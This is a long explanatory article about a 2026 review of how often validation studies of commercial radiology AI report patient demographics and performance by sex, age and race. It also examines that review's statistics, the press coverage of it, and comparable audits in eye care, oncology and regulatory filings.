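# The 2026 study of demographic reporting in medical AI

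## How radiology AI products are tested and described

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies that tested commercial artificial intelligence (AI) products for radiology, the branch of medicine that works from X-rays and other scans. Only 77 of them broke down both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age, or race and ethnicity.

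Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University in Japan published the review in *European Radiology* in June 2026. If its count is right, a hospital that wants to know whether a product works as well for women as for men will seldom find a published answer. This is a narrower claim than saying that medical AI is biased.

### From X-ray to score

Tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs, is a good example. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025, as Hindustan Times reported in *Global TB Report 2026* (2026). Chest X-rays can identify people who may have TB, but many clinics have nobody trained to read them, and trained readers often disagree. Several companies therefore sell software to read them.

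Most of this software works the same way. A deep neural network, a program that has learned from many example images what disease tends to look like, processes the X-ray and produces an abnormality score. The scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product (Scott et al., 2025). The clinic picks a threshold, and usually only people who score above it go on to a further test, normally a laboratory test of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs).

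Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis with qXR, which gives each person a score from 0 to 1. The score is not the probability that the person has the disease. Among people with a valid sputum result, only 2.9% of those who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 tested positive, compared with 23.7% of those who scored 0.9 or more. The software is therefore used to decide whom to test, and diagnosis depends on the laboratory result. In June 2025, WHO approved six such products for people aged 15 and over. In its notice, which the patient organisation EATG reposted as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO tells programmes to confirm every positive screen before treatment starts.

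The other products in the Osaka review work on bone X-rays, mammograms, brain scans and much else. The logic of testing them is similar.

### What a validation study measures

A validation study measures how well a finished product's results match an answer the researchers trust. It needs an external test set, meaning patients whose data the developer did not use to build the product. A network can do very well on images it has learned from and badly on new ones. For this reason, WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, part of its guidance on TB screening, accepts only evaluations that gave developers no access to their X-rays.

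The study also needs a reference standard, the method used to determine who has the disease. For TB this is usually a sputum test, either a culture that grows the bacterium or a molecular test that detects its genetic material.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients and the sputum test finds TB in 100 of them. If the software flags 84 of those 100, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 84%. If it also flags 90 of the 900 patients without TB and leaves the other 810 unflagged, its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The sensitivity figure is based only on the 100 patients with TB, even though the study has 1,000 patients.

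Prevalence is the share of patients in the test set who have the disease, here 10%. It affects the share of the software's flags that are correct. In the example, the software flags 174 people, of whom 84, or 48%, have TB. Suppose the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on 10,000 people, of whom only 2% have TB. It flags 168 of the 200 people who are ill and 980 of the 9,800 who are not, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. WHO puts TB prevalence below 5% where health workers screen the general population, and at 10–20% among people who come to a clinic with symptoms.

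Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, and changing it to raise one tends to lower the other. With qXR's threshold at 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation, Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9% and specificity fell to 83.6%. Researchers who want a single number that does not depend on the threshold use the area under the curve, or AUC. They plot a curve covering every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 minus specificity on the horizontal axis, as in *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*. The area beneath that curve is 1 for a perfect product and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without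 it.

In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) sent anonymised X-rays to the Chinese company InferVision, which ran its software on them without seeing the sputum results. Of the 1,890 patients in the analysis, 289 had TB. The software flagged 261 of them and missed 28, for a sensitivity of 90.3%. It also flagged 973 of the 1,601 patients without TB, for a specificity of only 39.2%. The AUC was 0.81. The researchers chose the threshold afterwards, on the same patients, to reach WHO's minimum sensitivity of 90%, so the 90.3% is not very impressive. The specificity is more informative because it shows how many false positives result from meeting that minimum.

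Such results depend on the patients in the test set as much as on the software. Three earlier studies of the same generation of qXR found specificities from under 50% to 62% at thresholds that gave 90% sensitivity, far below the Ugandan figure. Sung and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier studies' participants, who all had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Those studies left out the many healthy people whom the software can easily clear.

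The Ugandan study also has a weakness, because its researchers did not ask people who scored below 0.1 for sputum. These people were 83% of everyone screened, and the researchers had to assume how many of them had TB. Assuming 0.1% did, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold was 79.1%; assuming 0.3% did, it was 65.6%.

The choice of reference standard can also affect the result. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of the product CAD4TB, included an analysis that used radiologists' readings of the X-rays instead of sputum tests. The AUC was 0.790 against one radiologist and 0.805 against another. These figures measure how well the software agrees with a human reader, and both could miss the same case.

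Finally, a result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that companies regularly release new versions and present them as improvements. By the time a journal publishes a study, clinics may be using a later version.

### Three meanings of "demographic reporting"

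People use this phrase for three different disclosures, and a paper can make any of them without the others.

Usually only the developer knows the composition of a product's training data, such as how many of the images came from women, older people or Black patients. A lopsided training set is a reason to suspect that the product performs worse for some groups, but it does not show whether the product does.

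Another is the composition of the test set, meaning how many patients of each sex, age band, or racial or ethnic group the product was tested on in the validation study.

The last is subgroup performance, meaning sensitivity, specificity or a similar measure calculated separately for each group. Only this gives direct evidence of whether the product works equally well for all groups.

The Osaka review concerns test sets and subgroup performance. Walston and colleagues' spreadsheet for recording each study has columns for the composition of the test set and the results for each group, but none for training data. These are easy to confuse. Osaka Metropolitan University's press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), describes all 545 studies as having "reported demographic subgroup data", but according to the review, 392 did.

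The invented results table below, based on the example above, shows how a paper can describe its patients carefully but omit the most important information.

| Patients | Number | With TB | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 84% | 90% |
| Women | 470 | 40 | not given | not given |
| Men | 530 | 60 | not given | not given |
| Aged 15–39 | 520 | 55 | not given | not given |
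| Aged 40 and over | 480 | 45 | not given | not given |

The test set looks reasonably balanced, but the table doesn't show whether the software works equally well for women and men. The 84 patients it found could be 34 women and 50 men, which would make the sensitivity 85% for women and 83% for men, or 26 women and 58 men, which would make it 65% for women and 97% for men. The researchers could easily calculate sensitivity by sex and age, since they already have each patient's sex, age, score and sputum result, though the groups may be too small for the results to mean much.

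The Zambian study did report performance by sex, for 704 women (75 with TB) and 1,186 men (214 with TB). Sensitivity was 85.3% for women and 92.1% for men, while specificity was 47.9% for women and 33.6% for men. The software therefore missed a larger share of the women with TB and wrongly flagged a larger share of the men without it. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.81 for women and 0.80 for men, and Somwe and colleagues took this as a sign that the software was equally effective for both sexes. That seems too generous, because a clinic has to work at some threshold, and at the one in this study both sensitivity and specificity differed by sex. With only 75 ill women, though, the gap in sensitivity could be due to chance. Even when a paper reports subgroup performance, readers can get different impressions depending on which measure they look at. The study used software that was already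 trained, and the paper does not give the make-up of the training data.

### What market authorisation certifies

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may enter the market. In Europe, a device must carry the CE mark, which indicates that it conforms to European requirements. According to Walston and colleagues, FDA authorization and the CE mark show that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. The rules also do not require the manufacturer to publish the supporting evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

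Many devices reach the American market through a route that compares them with a similar device already on sale, known as a predicate. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, says reliance on this route is one of the things that discourage rigorous testing. Lunde searched for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025, and linked only 12 of them to peer-reviewed publications. The Osaka review, by contrast, found published validation studies for 252 products in radiology alone. Most likely Lunde's 12 are publications from registered trials, a much stricter test than the Osaka group applied. Some of the Osaka products may also be sold only in Europe, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either way, much of the evidence on these products is probably in files that outsiders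 cannot read.

### What a scoping review can establish

The Osaka study is a scoping review, which systematically searches for and maps the published research on a question. Unlike a meta-analysis, it does not pool the results of many studies into one estimate. The group wrote its protocol in advance and followed the standard guidelines for scoping reviews. On 29 November 2024, one member searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and the Health AI Register, a database of CE-marked products.

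A review of this kind can establish how often published studies report a given item, how that varies by area, and whether reporting is becoming more common. It can also show that there is too little material for a meta-analysis.

Walston and colleagues examined whether the information needed to detect bias was available. Their study cannot show whether any product is biased. They state that they did not quantify differences in performance between products, and they do not dispute the studies' published results. The press release has "copycat bias" in its headline and warns that medical AI "may be forming and amplifying" it, so a reader could easily think the group had detected some.

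The search also limits what can be concluded from the count. The group say they struggled to find relevant studies, partly because papers on commercial products carry no standard label, so the review may have missed some. It covers papers only up to the end of November 2024, which excludes the Zambian and Ugandan studies, both from 2025. When a paper gives no figures for women, the group cannot tell whether the researchers left them out or never calculated them.

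## What the 2026 review counted and found

Walston and colleagues began with 1,546 records, 868 from PubMed and 678 from the Health AI Register. They kept 545 studies, 239 from PubMed and 306 from the Register. Each product's page on the Register lists papers about it, and the group used a short script to copy the links.

A list like the Register can depend on what companies choose to provide. For example, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, took the product specifications for their online overview of CE-marked radiology software from the vendors. Walston and colleagues describe the Register as independently assembled, but if manufacturers influence which papers appear there, it may over-represent flattering ones. Any such bias doesn't seem to have affected the count much, since subgroup performance appeared in 15.7% of the studies from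 the Register and 14.6% of those from PubMed.

The PubMed search required a paper to use a word for radiology. The paper also had to either name one of nearly 200 companies or combine terms for AI, evaluation and commercial status with a mention of mammography, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-rays) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI, which uses magnetic fields instead). The list of imaging terms that Walston and colleagues print in their supplement doesn't include ordinary X-rays, so the search could easily miss a paper about a chest X-ray product from an unlisted company. Studies of chest X-ray products give results by group more often than most, so missing some of them may have slightly lowered the overall share of studies that do so.

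To be eligible, a study had to test a product on the FDA's list of AI devices or in EUDAMED, the European Union's device database. Part of the product had to learn from data, which ruled out software that follows fixed image-processing rules. The study also had to validate the product on radiological images from an external test set of human patients.

The group left out studies that used a product to measure something else, because such studies assume that the product works. They also left out studies of cost or workflow, conference abstracts, posters and company white papers. They accepted papers from before a product had its name if they could identify the product. Some of the 545 studies therefore tested software that was not yet on sale.

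### The rules for "reporting"

The review counted a study as reporting composition if it divided its patients into at least two groups by sex, age, or race or ethnicity and gave the number in each. It counted a study as reporting performance if the study gave the relevant measure, such as sensitivity, for at least two such groups.

Under this rule, a paper that gave only the average age of its patients and some measure of the spread, as medical papers commonly do, counted as not reporting age. Only 79 of the 545 studies (14%) passed, but the other 466 may still have given readers some idea of how old the patients were.

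The rule is reasonable, though, because test sets with the same average age can contain very different patients. If the average is 55, all the patients could be between 45 and 65, or half could be about 25 and half about 85, and the images would be very different. Readers also can't use an average to compare how well the software works in younger and older patients.

In other ways the rules are lenient. Two groups are enough, so a paper that split its patients at age 65 counted the same as one with six age bands. A paper did not have to report both sensitivity and specificity, or the number of patients with the disease in each group, although sensitivity depends on those patients alone. The Zambian tuberculosis study reported all of this for women and men, which was well beyond the minimum. The number of studies that allow a proper comparison is therefore probably lower than 77.

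### The main counts

| Category | Studies where it applies | Gave patient numbers per group | Gave performance per group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 (81%) | 62 (14%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 545 | 79 (14%) | 67 (12%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 (8%) | 9 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| Any of the three | 545 | 392 (72%) | 83 (15%) | 77 (14%) |

The first row is based on fewer studies because 92 tested products for only one sex, mostly for the breast or prostate. The difference between 83 and 77 in the last row comes from six studies that gave results by group without the number of patients in those groups.

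Four in five researchers gave the number of men and women, but only 16% of those gave the product's results for each sex.

The pattern is different for age. Few papers split their patients into age bands, but about half of those that did (40 of 79) also gave results for each band. Researchers probably seldom use age bands unless they want to compare results across them. Another 27 papers gave results by age without saying how many patients were in each band. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a low figure reflects a weakness in the software or chance in a small group of patients.

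Most studies did not report patients' race or ethnicity. Only 45 gave any breakdown, and in 12 of these the researchers acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group. A comparison between groups looks feasible in the other 33. Eight studies gave both the breakdown and the results by race or ethnicity.

Walston and colleagues conclude that "the failure to disclose critical patient demographics" is a key roadblock to measuring bias. Their figures support this for race and ethnicity, and for age if one accepts the strict rule, but not for sex, which 81% of the eligible studies disclosed. For sex, the obstacle is that researchers do not publish the analysis, a problem that should be much easier to fix than a lack of data.

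The headline figure also counts a study as reporting even if it covered only one category. According to the supplement's entries for the 77 studies, 49 gave both patient numbers and performance for only one of the three categories (sex, age, and race or ethnicity), and only two did so for all three. Another two, both breast studies, did so for age and race, the only categories that could be expected of them.

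The 77 studies range from eight to 55,581 patients, with a median of 1,099, and eight studies have fewer than 100. The largest is of a mammography product. The smallest, an MRI study of the abdomen, met the criteria for both sex and age, although eight patients are too few to reveal much about either.

For a hospital choosing software, the count by product is more useful than the count by study. The 545 studies cover 252 products from 142 manufacturers. The 77 studies that give both patient numbers and performance for at least one category cover 52 products from 38 manufacturers. About four in five of the products therefore have no such published study in the review. The count leaves out products with no eligible study.

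The evidence is also concentrated on a few products. The group found just one validation study each for 135 of the 252 products, and ten or more for only nine. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had the most, with 34. Nearly half of those (16) reported performance for at least one demographic group, compared with about 13% of the other 511 studies. As a result, roughly a fifth of all the studies with any results by group include this one product.

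### Body parts and types of scan

Reporting varies with the kind of image the software reads. The table below counts all 83 studies that reported performance by group, including the six without patient numbers. It leaves out nine studies of rarer or mixed types of scan, none of which reported performance by group.

| Type of scan | Studies | Gave patient numbers for any group | Gave performance for any group |
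|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 79 | 84% | 30% |
| Other X-ray, mostly bone | 63 | 84% | 30% |
| Mammography | 62 | 34% | 16% |
| CT | 215 | 79% | 10% |
| MRI | 90 | 69% | 8% |
| Ultrasound | 27 | 56% | 7% |

CT affects the overall result most because it accounts for 39% of the studies. Researchers testing CT products describe their patients almost as often as those testing chest X-ray products, but are only a third as likely to give results by group. If they had given results by group as often as the chest X-ray researchers, about 65 CT studies would have included them instead of 21, and the review's total would have been about 127 instead of 83.

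The figures by body part follow a similar pattern. Performance by demographic group appeared in 23% of bone and joint studies and 22% of lung studies, compared with 10% of heart studies and 8.5% of brain studies. The brain figure is based on 117 studies, so it is hard to attribute to chance.

It is less clear why X-ray studies do better, and Walston and colleagues do not test any explanation. Bone studies may do better because some products estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray. Girls' and boys' bones mature at different rates, so researchers testing such a product have a medical reason to report their results separately. For lung studies, tuberculosis screening may help, since the test sets are often large and public health researchers are used to breaking results down by age and sex.

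The low figure for mammography in the third column is easy to misread, because a breast study can't qualify by giving the number of men and women, as most other studies did. A breast study that gives only an average age counts as having reported no demographic data. Results by group appeared in 15% of breast studies, the same share as in the review as a whole. None of the 16 prostate studies gave patient numbers or performance for any group, and the rule on age is probably part of the reason for them too.

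### Whether reporting has improved

Researchers, journals and patient groups have called for better demographic reporting for years. To see whether reporting had increased, the review team used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with another quantity, here the year of publication. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 studies in 100 give results by demographic group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.04 per year would mean that these odds grow by 4% each year, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no change.

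| What the study reported | Odds ratio per year | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers, any category | 1.065 | 0.030 |
| Patient numbers by sex | 1.055 | 0.132 |
| Patient numbers by age | 1.132 | 0.014 |
| Patient numbers by race or ethnicity | 0.939 | 0.174 |
| Performance, any category | 1.039 | 0.347 |
| Performance by sex | 1.034 | 0.479 |
| Performance by age | 1.059 | 0.226 |
| Performance by race or ethnicity | 0.916 | 0.291 |

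The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real trend. The group treated values below 0.05 as significant, and none of the four trends in performance reporting meets that standard.

Walston and colleagues conclude in their discussion that performance reporting "has not become more common in recent years", which goes further than their data allow. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.959 to 1.127 per year. These yearly changes compound. Over ten years, the odds would fall by a third at the lower end (0.959^10 ≈ 0.66) and more than triple at the upper end (1.127^10 ≈ 3.3).

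Suppose 10% of studies gave results by group in some starting year. Ten years later, the share could be between 7% and 27%, with 14% as the best estimate. The review can't rule out a rise to 27%, which would be a substantial success for the people who have campaigned for better reporting. The group wrote in their abstract that they "found no evidence" of an increase, which is more accurate than saying there was none.

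The odds that a study gave any demographic breakdown of its patients rose by 6.5% a year, which would nearly double them in a decade. The odds of reporting age bands rose by 13% a year, enough to multiply them by about 3.5 over the same period. The group included both results in a table but gave them little attention. Their account of a field that has failed to respond to criticism would be fairer if it included them.

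I would not lean heavily on these increases either.

 

The group ran eight regressions. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The regressions overlap, so that figure is only a guide, but even the result for age would fail a strict correction for eight tests. Both estimates for race and ethnicity point downwards but are compatible with no change.

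The number of studies matters as well as the share that report results by group. According to the supplement, three of the 77 studies date from 2019, 20 from 2023 and 16 from 2024 up to the search in late November. Someone looking for evidence about a particular product has considerably more to read than a few years ago, even if that share has hardly changed.

The review also cannot show whether recent reforms have worked. Two of the reporting standards that Walston and colleagues recommend, TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI, came out in 2024 and 2025, so research teams had little or no chance to follow them in papers published by November 2024.

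### Company money and author ties

Manufacturers might keep unflattering results from being published. The researchers checked whether a study's funding, or its authors' links to the manufacturer, predicted whether it would report results by demographic group, adjusting both analyses for year of publication.

Funding details were available for 458 studies, and the manufacturer had sponsored 78 of them. The odds ratio for sponsorship was 1.010, which means almost no difference. According to the supplement, the 77 studies that gave both patient numbers and performance include 12 of the 78 sponsored studies (15%) and 55 of the 380 others with known funding (14%).

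However, the confidence interval runs from 0.492 to 1.92. If 14.5% of the other studies give results by group, the true share among sponsored studies could be as low as 8% or as high as 25%. With only 78 sponsored studies, the review could have missed a large effect in either direction.

Ties between authors and manufacturers were much more common. In 269 studies, at least one author had worked for the manufacturer, owned part of it, held stock options or received payments. The odds ratio was 0.736, with an interval from 0.437 to 1.23, so reporting may be less common where such ties exist, but the result is also compatible with no difference. The raw shares are nearly identical, at about 14% with or without ties. Most of the apparent gap must therefore come from the statistical adjustment or from the six studies that gave performance without patient numbers.

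These results count against the idea that company influence is the main reason studies don't report results by group. If it were, independent researchers should report them far more often than company-linked ones, and there is no sign that they do. Most of the studies with known funding had no money from the manufacturer, and the great majority of those gave no results by group either. It seems more likely that researchers in general don't think of this analysis as part of the job. However, the review doesn't cover studies that companies ran and never published, and one would expect those to have the most embarrassing results.

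### How far to trust the counts

One author searched the databases and filled in the spreadsheet, which the group acknowledge may have led to selection bias. Reviewers often work in pairs to catch each other's mistakes, and this review contains a few. The group report 139 confirmed cases for one tuberculosis study in the main paper but 132 in the supplement. They also put White patients at 64.8% of a typical test set in one part of the supplement and at 60% in another.

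Neither slip affects the main counts. The supplement's entries for the 77 studies add up to the published totals of 59 for sex, 40 for age and eight for race or ethnicity. Readers can't check the classification of the other 468 studies in the same way because the supplement does not list them.

An undercount is more likely than an overcount, because papers often put results by group in an appendix, where someone working through hundreds of papers could miss them. If the author missed such results in one of every 20 of the remaining studies, the total would rise from 77 to about 100, or 18% of the 545, and the main finding would still clearly hold.

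The group also gave every product equal weight, whether one clinic or several hundred used it. If the most widely used products are the best studied, a typical patient's scan may well go through software with better evidence than the counts suggest. Lunit INSIGHT CXR may be an example, but the group did not collect data on use.

Two calculations in the paper come closer to the question of bias. One shows how poor a product's results for a small group could be when its overall figure is good. The other estimates how many patients tuberculosis studies need to compare the sexes. The researchers offer both as illustrations of what could happen or what a study could detect, alongside four recommendations for better reporting.

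### The press release and the coverage

Osaka Metropolitan University publicised the review on 2 September 2026, almost three months after the journal published it. The university's account differs from the paper in several ways. For example, the university wrongly reported that all 545 studies had demographic data, when 153 had none by the group's rules.

The products in the review read medical scans, but the release opens with AI that picks up bias from the human-made content it "scrapes" and then repeats stereotypes about marginalised groups. This fairly describes a worry about chatbots and image generators, which learn from huge collections of internet text and pictures. Products that read scans can be biased too, but the opening would give readers the wrong idea of what the group studied.

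The university also misstates the evidence for its main claim. It reports that 67% of the tuberculosis datasets may be too small for a comparison between the sexes, and writes that this "revealed" that performance reporting has not become more common. Dataset size doesn't show whether reporting has changed over time. The claim about trends comes from the regressions on publication year, which the university mentions only in passing in its release, without giving their wide margin of error.

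Only eight of 545 studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity. The university's release begins with marginalised groups but omits this figure, the most relevant one in the paper. It gives the combined figure of 77 instead, and most of those studies qualified because of their data on sex or age.

The headline uses the term "medical AI", although the review covered only radiology. Walston and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their counts cannot be applied to software that reads electrocardiograms or predicts which patients will deteriorate. Even so, the research news services AlphaGalileo and Asia Research News distributed the same headline and text.

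Of the validation studies in the review, 72% reported at least some demographic data, but most did not report performance by group. *Is Your Radiology AI Biased?*, an OC Academy blog post for doctors, is therefore wrong to say that most validation studies neglect demographic data. The post also blames developers for not making results by group a priority, which is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that about half the studies had no evident link between their authors and the manufacturer.

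PRESTO, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, funded the review. In the AlphaGalileo version of its release, Osaka Metropolitan University adds that the authors declare relationships with a company called Medical AI Promotion Institute, Inc., but it does not describe those relationships. As of early December 2026, no letter, reply or correction concerning the review appears to have been published.

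## What other audits of demographic reporting have found

The Osaka review covers a single specialty, and one person did the counting. Other groups have made similar counts in eye care, cancer and dementia, and in the files that regulators publish. Their percentages vary widely. Race appears in 5% of cancer papers but 36% of eye papers, and two audits of nearly the same American devices found no demographic data for 78% and 96% of them. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in what the auditors read and what they counted as reporting.

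Most of the audits cover only the composition of a dataset. Few auditors checked whether studies reported subgroup performance, which matters more. The Osaka group found that 15% of studies did.

### Journal papers

*Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) covers 268 papers published in highly cited eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. In these papers, researchers developed an AI model with patients' data, whereas the Osaka group looked at tests of commercial products. Sex was reported in 122 of the papers (46%), and race, ethnicity or ancestry in 96 (36%). A paper counted as reporting an item if its authors stated that they had collected it, a looser rule than the Osaka group's, which required at least two groups with a number for each.

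The figure for sex would be higher if the team had not counted gender separately. Gender appeared in 35 papers (13%). Their discussion gives 58.6% for "gender or sex", which is the sum of the two counts and so is correct only if no paper reported both. Only 43 papers acknowledged a limitation related to race, ethnicity or ancestry, although 172 reported no data on any of these.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, requires its grantees to report sex, race and ethnicity. But the 90 papers with NIH funding reported sex about as often as the rest (49%), and only 46% reported race. Among these papers, race reporting rose from 1 of 9 in 2020 to 31 of 43 in 2021, then fell to 4 of 22 in 2022 and was 5 of 16 in the first half of 2023. Ong and colleagues cautiously suggest that attention to health inequality during the COVID-19 pandemic raised reporting for a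 year and then faded.

The 2021 peak can't be right as published. According to the paper's main results, only 20 of all 83 papers from 2021 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, so 31 of the NIH-funded papers among them can't have reported race. Gender has the same problem, with 12 NIH-funded papers reporting it in 2021 but only five papers in total. Perhaps someone assigned papers to the wrong year. The peak is therefore poor evidence that public attention changes what researchers report. Race reporting in the 74 papers with American data also peaks in 2021, at 7 of 16, but chance could easily produce such a peak with numbers this small. The paper also misprints the overall share of those 74 that reported race as 48.31%, when 21 of 74 is 28%.

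The team also checked whether the NIH-funded papers used the NIH's own terms. Ten of the 41 papers that reported race used them, but only one of the 31 that reported ethnicity did. The check was strict, since a paper failed if it described its patients' sex as "women" and "men" instead of "female" and "male". More worryingly, only seven of the 41 papers that reported race explained how the researchers had determined it.

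A second eye-care audit is closer in design to the Osaka review, because it covers products that regulators have approved. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, by Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (a different Ong), covers software in Europe, Australia and the United States that reads images of the eye. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices*, the team found 36 products and 131 clinical evaluations of them. Of the evaluations, 52% reported age, 51% sex and 21% ethnicity. Of the products, 19% had no peer-reviewed evidence on accuracy or outcomes.

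The hospital's announcement shares a fault with Osaka's. Its opening describes a lack of transparency about training data, including age, gender and ethnicity, but its percentages are for the clinical evaluations.

Both eye audits found race or ethnicity reported far more often than the 8% found by the Osaka group. Eye researchers may have a medical reason to record it, as with bone-age software, though no one has tested this explanation. More than two-thirds of the products in the Moorfields review look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which this disease looked different in different ethnic groups, even when patients were similar in age and blood sugar control.

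Reporting of race was lowest in cancer research. D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, examined 118 papers from 2016 to 2021. Age was reported in 69 (58%), sex in 60 (51%) and race in six (5%). The counting rule was generous, since a paper needed to report an item for only one of its training or validation sets. A paper that described only the patients the model had learned from still counted.

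None of these three audits measured how often researchers gave results by group. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* did, but it covers software for spotting developmental problems such as autism, not radiology software. It rates subgroup reporting as the weakest area it assessed. Only one tool, SenseToKnow, had published evidence of stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. For another tool, which works from health records, researchers had published an AUC of 0.82 for boys only, which doesn't allow a comparison with girls and wouldn't satisfy the Osaka rule.

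### Regulators' documents

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised, with a summary of the evidence for most of them. Europe has no dedicated public list of this kind (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). As a result, nearly every audit of regulators' documents covers American ones, and auditors repeatedly read the same files.

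Early audits found little demographic reporting. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes a survey by the news outlet STAT of 161 AI products that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Public documents for 73 of the products disclosed how much patient data the manufacturer had used for validation. The documents for 13 of those 73 also gave a breakdown by gender, and for seven they gave the racial make-up. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a later count of 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021, in which 4% of the summaries gave participants' demographics.

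The best-known figures come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), in which Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues covered 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, they found that 77.9% of the device summaries gave no demographic data and only 3.6% gave race or ethnicity.

That share has probably risen since. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the summaries of all 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 73 (43.5%) reported patients' sex and 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. If the two teams applied similar rules, manufacturers disclosed race for about as many devices in 2024 as in the previous 28 years together (3.6% of 692, or about 25). The abstract states that 15.5%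 of devices "provided demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. The share rises to 45.8% when sex is included.

Windecker and colleagues looked for something closer to results by group. They reviewed all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to the end of August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of those 505, 145 (29%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) had information on age subgroups. The team set out to record whether each summary gave baseline characteristics for these subgroups, so some of the 145 may only describe the women and men in the study, without reporting how the device performed for each sex. Only 183 of the 505 had a published sensitivity even for all patients together.

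*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent audit of the summaries. The team downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and scored them against six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness. A summary met the fairness principle if it contained a subgroup analysis, a strategy for reducing bias or an evaluation of differences in performance between populations. The team found that 130 summaries met it, which they report as 25%.

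That 25% is 130 of 519 summaries. The team had first excluded another 586 in which they found no evidence related to their criteria, which makes the field look better than it is. A summary with nothing on any of the six principles has nothing on fairness, so it belongs in the count. Including the excluded summaries lowers the figure to 12% (130 of 1,105). Even 12% may overstate demographic reporting, because the subgroups could be clinical and the team's notes on what to accept include steps such as randomising the order of cases.

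The trend is more encouraging. Among the summaries Salih and colleagues kept, the share that passed the fairness assessment rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The odds of passing rose by about 36% a year, far above 12.7%, the highest yearly rise compatible with the Osaka group's data on journal papers. With about 100 summaries a year on average, chance is an unlikely explanation. But Salih and colleagues don't show how many summaries they excluded each year, so the share among all summaries may have risen more slowly or faster. Their finding that transparency "has not meaningfully improved" is about a different measure, whether a summary covered at least three of the six principles.

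Japan's regulator approves far fewer products, and the products' documents contain almost nothing about patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examines the package inserts of the 20 AI radiology products that Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency had approved by the end of 2024. A package insert is the legally required document that tells doctors what a product does and how to use it.

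The team counted an insert's demographic data as complete if it covered age, sex and one of nationality, ethnicity or race. None of the 20 inserts met this standard. Sixteen had no demographic breakdown, three named the country the cases came from, and one, for a product that examines fetal hearts, gave the patients' age as "fetus". No manufacturer reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

Manufacturers can evidently break down results when they want to. Three inserts reported performance separately for each make of scanner, and one lung product's sensitivity ranged from 65% to 69% across makes. Twelve products had been tested by having doctors read scans with and without the software, and the inserts for 11 of them described how experienced the doctors were. A hospital can therefore learn more from the inserts about the scanners and the doctors than about the patients. Some test sets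 were tiny, with as few as 30 cases, so splitting them by sex or age would have revealed very little.

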